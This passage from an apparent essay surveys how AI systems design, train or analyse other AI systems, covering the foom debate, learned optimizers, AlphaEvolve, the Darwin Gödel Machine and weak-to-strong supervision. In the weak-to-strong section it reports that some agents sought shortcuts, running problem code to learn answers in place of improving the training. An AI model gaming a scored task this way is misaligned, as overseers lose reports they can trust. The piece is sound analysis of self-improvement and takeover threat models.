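Some of these omissions have a large effect on efficiency. Karpathy's later program nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the code to the hardware and 8 from better training data. These factors multiply to the right total, but they are guesses. If they are roughly right, improving the few hundred lines of code at the centre was a minor part of the gain.

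### Yudkowsky and Hanson on architecture and content

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind, to account for most of it. He pointed out that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar genes and brain anatomy.

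Hanson thought ability comes mostly from content, meaning the many facts, skills and methods that accumulate piece by piece. He dismissed the idea that anyone could produce human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He had more sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

Hanson also worked through what Yudkowsky's view would require. Suppose that there are twenty deep insights, and each makes a system twice as effective, just enough to help it find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by

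$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

He thought even this would fall far short of what a small project needs to overtake the whole world, which would take many more insights or much more powerful ones.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is about how much more ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He argued that human ancestors evolved better brains under fairly steady selection, without each improvement taking vastly longer than the last. *AI self-improvement is possible* adds that the genetic changes between early mammals and early apes were much larger than those between early apes and humans, though the later changes brought the larger gain in intelligence.

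Culture is an alternative explanation for that gain, and it favours Hanson. Once people could copy one another's discoveries, content could build up over generations without further changes to the brain. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before they took up farming, so a brain of the right design wasn't enough. *AI self-improvement is possible* also reports Hanson's argument that neither people nor institutions have become ultra-intelligent by improving themselves. Yudkowsky can answer that people have never been able to edit their own brains.

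Hanson turned out to be wrong about raw data. Language models are general programs trained on text, and they can do far more than Cyc ever could. But they need an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his emphasis on content. They also came from a large industry, whereas Yudkowsky had expected advanced AI to emerge from a small group, according to a footnote in *Foom & Doom 1*.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the effect of proprietary techniques in 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the most capable models, differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, which leaves little for any one company's secret techniques to explain. Nearly all of these models share the same basic architecture, though, so the comparison can't show what a different architecture would achieve.

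### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that such an architecture exists, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the layers do, but this one design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

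Byrnes expects the core to need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. He puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years to perform that many, but Byrnes assumes that real developers would use at least ten data-centre chips.

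He also thinks that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that in his reading assumes millions of person-years. He expects the jump to take two years at most and not to depend on recursive self-improvement.

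One objection is that if the core were simple, somebody would arguably have found it already. Byrnes answers that an idea can be elegant in hindsight and still take decades to discover, citing computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework for cause and effect as an example. This explains how a simple core could have gone undiscovered, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. He estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took many years of research. He also expects inefficient versions of any new design to work first on large clusters, so someone with far more computing power should be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming chip can train a superintelligence.

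Greenblatt uses the record of DeepMind's Go programs to estimate how gradual the change might be. He calculates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take about 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes had cited AlphaZero as a system that needed little extra research to make that step. Both can be right, because a developer may need a hundred times more compute but little new research.

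Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argues from evolution that the core probably isn't all-or-nothing. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm must have developed through steps that were each useful. There might be twenty such innovations, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Finding a few might produce a mediocre system, with years of work left to find the rest. Someone else objects that engineers needn't follow evolution's order. A person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

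Some readers doubt that anything central is missing. One comment under *Foom & Doom 1* says that several alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, match it but don't substantially exceed it. The commenter infers that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If so, the transformer may already be about as good as a simple core can be. But a reply notes that all of these alternatives use the same general approach to training, which could be the bottleneck. A reader who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thinks that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, the parts that language models lack are elsewhere in the brain and could be added to them.

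### Consequences for the speed of improvement

If most ability comes from compact code, an AI designer could read the whole program in seconds, change a line and send copies anywhere. Finding one missing idea might produce a large jump in ability, and rivals could easily copy it. But the jump would speed up research only once unless the faster research uncovered more similar insights, and a very simple core might contain few of them.

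If ability lies mostly in the weights, changing the training code does not change the existing model. An AI system could rewrite nanoGPT in a minute and still have 2 terabytes of parameters from the old version. It would have to retrain to benefit, so training time slows each cycle. Some improvements don't require full retraining, such as faster code for running a finished model, or a short round of further training that starts from the existing weights.

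Progress spreads even more slowly if ability consists of many separate skills. In a system with a thousand equally important skills, doubling performance on one raises the average by only 0.1%. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. Developers of language models might collect files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for training, while a person learns on the job. Greenblatt's side replies that future AI systems could do this development work themselves. That would speed it up considerably, but each skill would still need its own data or practice, and some of that practice would happen in real time.

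A short program trains existing language models, their weights hold most of their knowledge, and developers add some skills separately. The speed of self-improvement therefore depends on which part limits the next gain, and we can't identify that part by comparing file sizes.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The history of language models offers some evidence on whether progress depends mostly on a few large advances in architecture or on the gradual accumulation of small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the transformer made a huge difference and estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together probably raised efficiency less than tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most individual innovations bring small gains. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined a public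 competition to speed up nanoGPT and estimates that, with the data and model size fixed, algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year.

This record fits one major insight followed by much smaller refinements. It doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects a different kind of system and thinks the slow refinements reflect language models' dependence on data and compute. His view would gain strong support if a small group with a few chips matched systems that need whole data centres. Each year that large language models keep improving and no such rival appears counts somewhat against his view, but his forecast for the new design was 5 to 25 years.

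In a more direct experiment, researchers could change a model's training algorithm while keeping its data and compute fixed, then test it on many unrelated tasks. If most scores rise together, the change has improved something general. If scores rise mainly where developers have added relevant data, content accounts for more of the gain. Researchers could also try the genomic bottleneck on a large language model. If a generator of a few megabytes could produce weights that work well without further training, most of the 2 terabytes would be unnecessary. If the resulting network kept its ability to learn but lost its knowledge, that would support Turing's division between mechanism and blank sheets.

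The clearest test would compare a machine and a person with similar experience. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes claims that no existing general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but expects them to resemble current methods. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EZ-V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

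## Experiments with AI systems that design or analyse others

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) at Google Brain used a small neural network, which they called a controller, to design much larger ones. The controller had two layers of 35 units each, or roughly 20,000 parameters excluding its input and output connections. The largest image classifier they built from its designs had 37.4 million parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many.

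### Designing networks by trial and error

The search repeated four steps.

1. The controller proposed a design as a list of choices, such as how many filters to put in each layer. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across an image.)
2. A program built the network and trained it from scratch on 45,000 small photographs, going through the whole set 50 times.
3. The program scored the trained network on another 5,000 photographs.
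4. It then adjusted the controller, so that choices from high-scoring designs became more likely and choices from low-scoring ones less likely.

The adjustment in the last step follows a simple formula:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_{\theta} \log P_{\theta}(\text{design})$$

Here θ is the controller's parameters, *R* is the new design's score and *b* is a running average of earlier scores. The last factor is the direction to move θ that makes the design more likely. The update therefore raises the probability of designs that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below.

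After some final tuning, the best of the 12,800 networks misclassified 4.47% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and cut the error to 3.65%. The nearest comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, though another reached 3.46%. People also chose the photographs, the scoring rule and the available components, and the controller found a good combination of those components.

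The controller did learn to search. Zoph and Le compared it with a program that picked designs at random, and the controller's best networks were clearly better. In another experiment, it designed a component for language models after testing only about 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a model using that component beat the best published model on a standard text-prediction test. An efficient search needs the scores of past designs to be a useful guide to new ones, and they were, at least in the design spaces that Zoph and Le defined.

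### Testing costs more than designing

The cost of such a search is the number of candidates, *N*, times the cost of handling each one:

$$\text{search cost} = N \times (c_{\text{propose}} + c_{\text{test}})$$

The controller needs about 2 million multiplications to propose a design as a list of 100 choices. One of the networks it designed had 4.2 million parameters, each used in at least one multiplication per image. Fifty passes through 45,000 images therefore need more than 9 × 10¹² multiplications, not counting the calculations for adjusting the parameters. By this rough count, testing a design took over four million times as many multiplications as proposing it. Zoph and Le ran 800 graphics chips (GPUs) at once to test the candidates.

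Nearly all the compute in neural architecture search went into testing candidate designs rather than running the controller that proposed them. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), Pham and colleagues cut GPU time about a thousandfold by letting candidates reuse one another's trained parameters instead of starting from scratch. This made the scores less reliable, because parameters that suit many designs at once may not show how well any one of them could perform after proper training.

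### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors measured in training into changes to a network's parameters. Most developers use a formula designed by people, such as Adam. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, which takes in each parameter's recent history and outputs the next change. An outer loop trains the optimizer by having it train many practice networks, measuring how well they do, and adjusting the optimizer accordingly. Because the optimizer handles parameters one at a time, it can work on a network of any size.

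The largest attempt, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google, 2022), used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing for the outer loop (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). The part of VeLO that handles individual parameters had only two layers of four units, and a larger network set its weights. On about half of 83 test problems, VeLO needed less than a quarter as many training steps as Adam, but each problem was small enough for one chip to finish within an hour. VeLO fell behind well-tuned alternatives on networks above roughly 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. Few of the networks it had practised on had as many as about 25 million parameters.

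Independent tests also failed to reproduce the speed-up. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four benchmark tasks. VeLO wasn't faster and didn't consistently reach a lower error, even though the standard optimizers ran on their default settings. It also still needed some tuning, because the user has to specify the number of training steps, and a poor choice could keep it from reaching the target. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO's original test problems were too similar to its practice networks.

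A later learned optimizer took far less compute to train than VeLO and worked on larger models. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer with eight units per layer, or a few hundred parameters, in 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO had used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ. The new optimizer practised on networks that classified images of only 8 by 8 pixels. It still trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its practice problems, without becoming unstable, and did somewhat better than a well-tuned version of Adam.

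Part of the explanation is that Moudgil and colleagues gave the optimizer less to do. It chooses only the relative changes to the parameters, and people still tune the overall step size for each job. They also added a processing step borrowed from Muon, a recent optimizer designed by people. On a model with 124 million parameters, the best version of Celo2 reached an error of 3.3559, practically the same as Muon's 3.3564. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and each training step takes about 1.3 times as long. On this evidence, a tiny system can improve a network millions of times its size, but only about as well as the best human-designed formula.

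More than one laboratory has found that training such optimizers takes little compute. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports training five kinds on a single GPU in between 3 and 6½ hours each. Testing optimizers on small practice problems also takes little compute, and the approach works as long as success on those problems carries over to large networks, though VeLO suggests that it may not.

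### AlphaEvolve

Zoph and Le's controller chose from a fixed set of options. A language model can write any program, which gives it a far larger space of designs to search, but it is also a far larger model than the controller. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to write programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. The language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that the next round draws on. The database also keeps programs that differ from one another, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

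Its most relevant success was speeding up Gemini's own training. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel (a short routine that a chip runs repeatedly) 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, and reduced the human work of optimising a kernel from weeks to days. Google Cloud adds that a better way of scheduling jobs recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

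These savings are a form of feedback, since a system built on Gemini made Gemini cheaper to train, but they are small compared with ordinary progress. If the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months, it falls by 1% about every three and a half days. AlphaEvolve would have to find a 1% saving twice a week to sustain that pace on its own. For a company that spends billions on chips, a 1% saving can still pay for many searches.

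Reports of larger gains come from outside Google. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to quadruple the training speed of a model of forces between atoms. The significance of these speedups depends heavily on how well people had optimised the original code, which the summary doesn't describe.

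Testing takes most of the computing time here too, at least when each test is a long computation. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a tighter mathematical limit on how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. Each program AlphaEvolve wrote ran for about five hours on one GPU before it received a score, so a thousand programs would take that GPU about seven months. The search went better when each program started from the best solution its parent had found, which made use of the earlier computation. Checking the result afterwards, with a separate calculation in exact arithmetic, was much easier than finding it.

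People did more than write the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They often noticed hidden constraints only after a search had produced an answer that met the stated goal but not the intended one. GPU-hours don't measure this work, which would become a bottleneck if everything else ran faster.

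### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same kind of search to the designer. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. The system is a coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive reviews the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a change to its own code and produces a modified child. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may later become a parent. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the system's published results.

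On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the original agent solved 20% of the problems and its best descendant solved 50%. The agents doing the designing and the agents they produced all ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the improvement came from changes to the program around it. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, detect empty fixes, and write several fixes before choosing one. Writing several fixes uses more inference compute per problem, so part of the rise came from extra compute rather than greater efficiency.

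The developers also ran a version in which an unchanging agent made all the modifications, and it reached 39%. Self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for 11 of the 30 percentage points gained, and search by a fixed designer for the other 19. Without the archive, the system reached only 23%, presumably because a change that looks poor at first may be a step towards a good one. Li and colleagues point out that two agents pursuing the same idea, finer control over editing, scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The idea was evidently of little use until its implementations had been tested.

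A full run took about two weeks. People chose the tests and wrote the rules for the archive and for selecting parents, and the system couldn't change any of these. It also couldn't train a better language model, though most of its ability came from the model it used.

### Agents that speed up training

Other experiments test whether language models can improve the code that trains a language model. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, published in 2025 by a team led by researchers at Meta, tests whether agents can reproduce improvements that people have already made. It uses the public competition to speed up nanoGPT training, which involves a model of 124 million parameters and eight GPUs. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the code behind one record and has to match the speed of the next. Without hints, agents built on leading models of early 2025 recovered less than a fifth of the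 human speed-ups. They struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the improvements, which the human record-setters had to devise themselves.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks the new model to make the program run faster. Anthropic sets the task and measures the result. The average speed-up was about 3 times for its best model in May 2025 and about 52 times for its best model in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

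The increase from 3 to 52 measures how much better the designers have become at one fixed job. It isn't a 17-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training, because the starting program lacks improvements that a company's production code already contains. The job also uses a small model on an ordinary processor, so the designers can test many changes quickly, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI can't be tested that way.

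Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, released in March 2026, started from much better code. An agent repeatedly edits the training program of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text. Karpathy wrote the instructions and chose the test. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a 24-layer model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

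An 11% saving on code that people had already tuned is arguably more impressive than a large multiple on untuned code. It is also more relevant to a feedback loop, which depends on finding further gains after the easy ones are gone. The changes carried over to a model twice as deep, which is encouraging because such transfer would let agents search on small models and apply what they find to large ones. But success at twice the depth is little evidence that a five-minute trial can identify improvements for a training run that lasts months.

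### Describing a network's parts

The best-known attempt to automate the analysis of neural networks used a much more capable model than the one being analysed. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons (units that become more or less active depending on the text) in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

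GPT-4 first read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "references to films". Then, given only the description and some new text, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each word. The score measured how well the predictions tracked the true activity, with 1 for a perfect match. Most descriptions scored poorly. Descriptions of just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, scored 0.8 or more. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short and accurate description may not exist for them.

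Descriptions by GPT-4 scored higher than those by weaker models but lower than those by humans. Scores fell when the model being analysed was larger. The method also used a lot of computation, because a model far larger than GPT-2 had to process many passages for every neuron. As in the design experiments, much of the computation went into checking the answers.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), the research organisation Transluce trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to describe individual neurons, and used it on another model of the same size. By the project's own automated measure, the descriptions were about as good as those of human experts. A specialised analyst therefore doesn't need to be larger than the model it studies, at least for describing neurons separately. Such descriptions don't show how thousands of neurons work together, which someone redesigning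 the network would presumably want to know.

A much smaller model can do the analysis when the question is narrower. A probe is a small classifier that detects one thing in a large model's internal activity, such as a sign that a user is asking for help with an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Google's model and tested about 2,500 designs in one large search. A large AI system thus designed small classifiers to monitor a model similar to itself.

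The researchers had to supervise the search closely. They repeatedly ran a small trial, found that its designs did worse on fresh data than on the data used for scoring, worked out why, and started again. They also trained each probe several times to average out luck. A search that tests thousands of candidates will find some that only look good, and it will find more of them as each candidate takes less compute to test.

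### Weak supervisors and strong students

A small system might also contribute by supplying the answers from which a larger one learns. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

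$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the strong model could get 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered half of the gap, while one that only copies its supervisor has recovered none.

When GPT-4 was trained on a range of language tasks using labels from a GPT-2-level model, plain training recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The training compute of the models in the study varied by a factor of ten million, so weak supervision worked across some very large differences in compute.

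The effect of the size difference between supervisor and student depended on the task. On language tasks, larger students tended to recover a larger share of the performance gap from the same supervisor. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less from the same supervisor, and the smallest supervisors were almost useless. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the share recovered rarely exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

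This is probably because the student, GPT-4, already knew most of what it needed. It had learned grammar and facts in its original training, and the imperfect labels were enough to indicate which of its abilities to use, though they couldn't teach it much that was new. A weak supervisor of this kind directs abilities the strong model already has, so the student's performance shouldn't be counted as something the supervisor designed.

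In 2026 researchers at Anthropic gave this research problem to AI agents. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. People wrote the problem, provided the models and kept the correct answers on a separate server that returned only scores. Two human researchers had spent a week testing existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

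The best method carried over well to mathematics, where it recovered 94%, but it recovered only 47% on programming. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's real training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also looked for shortcuts, such as running the code in a programming problem to learn the answer instead of improving the training. The agents were clearly good at raising a score they could check repeatedly. It is much less clear whether they discovered anything general about weak supervision, and small tests can't rule out failures at larger scale like the one with Claude Sonnet 4.

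### Which designers were small

The table lists each AI system beside the one it designed or analysed. Companies usually don't publish the size of recent language models, but the recent ones in the table are almost certainly far larger than GPT-2 or nanochat.

| Experiment | Designer or analyst | Product or subject | Work spent on the search or its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | about 20,000 parameters | 7.1 million; 37.4 million after changes by hand | 12,800 networks trained |
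| Metz and colleagues (VeLO) | over 1 million | competitive up to about 500 million | about 4,000 TPU-months |
| Moudgil and colleagues (Celo2) | a few hundred | 1.3 billion | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | an agent using the same model | 80 rounds of coding tests |
| autoresearch | a large language model | nanochat | about 700 five-minute runs |
| Neuron descriptions | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | predictions for 307,200 neurons |
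| Weak-to-strong training | GPT-2 level | GPT-4 | one training run per pairing |

The AI designers that were much smaller than the systems they helped produce all worked within narrow limits. Zoph and Le's controller chose from a fixed list of options, and Celo2 fills in one formula inside a training program that people wrote. The designers that can rewrite a whole program are large language models, and so far researchers have mostly used them on smaller models or pieces of code. Ord counts learned optimizers and Karpathy's experiment among the "minor examples" of partly automated AI research, which seems fair. In every case, people chose the goal and the test.

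Some recursion has occurred even in small systems. VeLO's practice problems included training other learned optimizers, and in 2020 Metz and colleagues had used a learned optimizer to train itself. This loop didn't lead to runaway improvement, and there was little reason to expect it to. The optimizer's structure and the practice problems stayed fixed, so it could at most reach the best version of one design.

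None of these experiments directly measures how large a designer needs to be. That would take a series of language models, from perhaps one billion parameters to a trillion, each trying to improve the same training program with the same number of GPU-hours for tests. If the small models improved the program nearly as much as the large ones, the size of the designer would hardly limit the feedback loop. The AlphaEvolve team ran a limited comparison of this kind in 2025, when it replaced its usual mix of Gemini models with a single small one and got worse results. But the comparison covered only two mathematical problems, neither of which involved making AI training more efficient.

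A small model's low running cost might also make up for its weaker proposals. Suppose it costs a hundredth as much to run as a large model, and one in 1,000 of its proposals works, compared with one in 100 of the large model's. Per dollar spent on proposals, the small model finds ten times as many improvements. But if each proposal then needs a five-hour GPU test that costs far more than writing it, the large model finds almost ten times as many improvements per dollar, because fewer of its tests fail. Expensive experiments therefore favour large models, and small models have their best chance where a test takes seconds.

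## Efficiency gains before language models

Computer scientists have been finding faster ways to solve the same problems since the 1940s, long before language models, and on many of those problems progress stopped. This history also helps separate software gains from hardware gains, because an old program can often run on a new computer, and a new program can sometimes run on an old one.

### Textbook algorithms

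In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the claim rested on one example, software for linear programming. To see how typical that example was, they listed the problems discussed in 57 textbooks and traced the solutions through more than 1,100 research papers. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each containing the methods that give exact solutions to one problem.

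About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. For most of that 14%, the first solution took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplied the work. Someone then found a method whose work grew much more slowly, a gain that no plausible improvement in hardware could have matched.

The size of a gain also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose that one method takes *n*² steps to process *n* items and a better one takes *n* log₂ *n*, as simple and fast sorting methods roughly do. The better method is faster by a factor of

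$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows.

| Items | Time with *n*² steps | Time with *n* log₂ *n* steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 0.03 microseconds | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 0.01 milliseconds | 100 |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 30 seconds | 33 million |

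If each step of the better method took 20 times as long, it would be slower for lists of fewer than about 140 items. Someone whose computer could handle only short lists would have no reason to adopt it and might not notice that it was an important discovery.

The same effect appears in Sherry and Thompson's data. Only 18% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand items, compared with 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes, and it overtook hardware only at about a trillion items.

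These figures come from formulas that ignore constant factors, such as the factor of 20 above. When Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in 65% of the families, the improvements were nearly the same size. But the study leaves out methods that give approximate answers, such as neural networks.

### Sudden jumps and proven limits

Progress on a single textbook problem usually comes in a few large jumps. The maximum subarray problem asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first solution, in 1977, took about *n*³ steps. Solutions that took *n*² and *n* log *n* steps followed within two years, and in 1982 Kadane found one that took *n*. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain is a trillion-fold. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a roughly 30,000-fold gain from hardware over 30 years.

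Nobody can reduce the growth rate further, because any method has to read every number at least once. The improvement averages about 87% a year from 1977 to 2021, but all of it happened in the first five years. A high average rate is therefore not evidence that algorithms for a problem are still improving.

Sorting reached its limit even earlier, in 1945, when von Neumann devised merge sort. Its running time grows as *n* log *n*, the proven minimum for any method that sorts by comparing items. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest it may have fallen because some algorithms were already optimal, the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods, but they can't tell which mattered most.

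No one has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a neural network to a given ability, so training efficiency could be close to its limit or many orders of magnitude away from it.

### Solvers

Practical programs tend to improve more smoothly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed logic solvers, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, and the algorithmic gains were fairly smooth over periods of a few years.

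Some of the cleanest data came from competitions between SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Grace compared the best times, on similar hardware, for 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. The average time fell by 35% over two years, or about 19% a year. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

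Other records suggest much faster progress. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected examples of solvers' progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement that new hardware couldn't have produced in two years. But he picked these problems with hindsight, whereas competition organizers choose problems before anyone knows how the new solvers will perform. Even his list included one problem that no solver finished within the time limit in any year.

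*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later experiment in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared software and hardware progress directly. They ran 2019 SAT solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of software progress helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress.

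Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear problems and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, while hardware became about 20 times faster. The algorithmic gains amount to a doubling in speed every 6 years for linear problems and every 3.4 years for mixed-integer ones.

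Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi, tested successive commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems with the hardware held fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculate from his results that solver speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They caution that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains, and that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress.

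The two results cover different periods and problems, so they don't directly contradict each other. They also treat hard problems differently. Bixby recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a solver failed to finish, which understates the gain. Koch and colleagues say their averages also considerably underestimate progress, because modern solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones couldn't solve. No speed-up can be calculated for those problems, since the old solvers have no finishing time to compare.

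A method with a better theoretical growth rate can still be slower in practice. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), the ellipsoid method for linear programming has a guarantee on running time that the older simplex method lacks, but no version of it has performed well on real problems. Programmers got impressive results with improved versions of simplex instead.

In some fields it is hard to isolate the contribution of software. The largest number ever factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, but the computing time spent on each record had also increased about ten-thousandfold since 1990. The reported gains in physics simulations are more impressive. For one kind of model used to study magnetism, hardware brought a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms brought a further ten-million-fold gain. Grace notes that these figures come from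 a report written to argue for funding simulations, and that the examples were probably chosen to show simulations at their best.

### Chess engines

Chess programs have improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points.) Grace's data were consistent with hardware causing about half of this improvement, though the estimates were very noisy.

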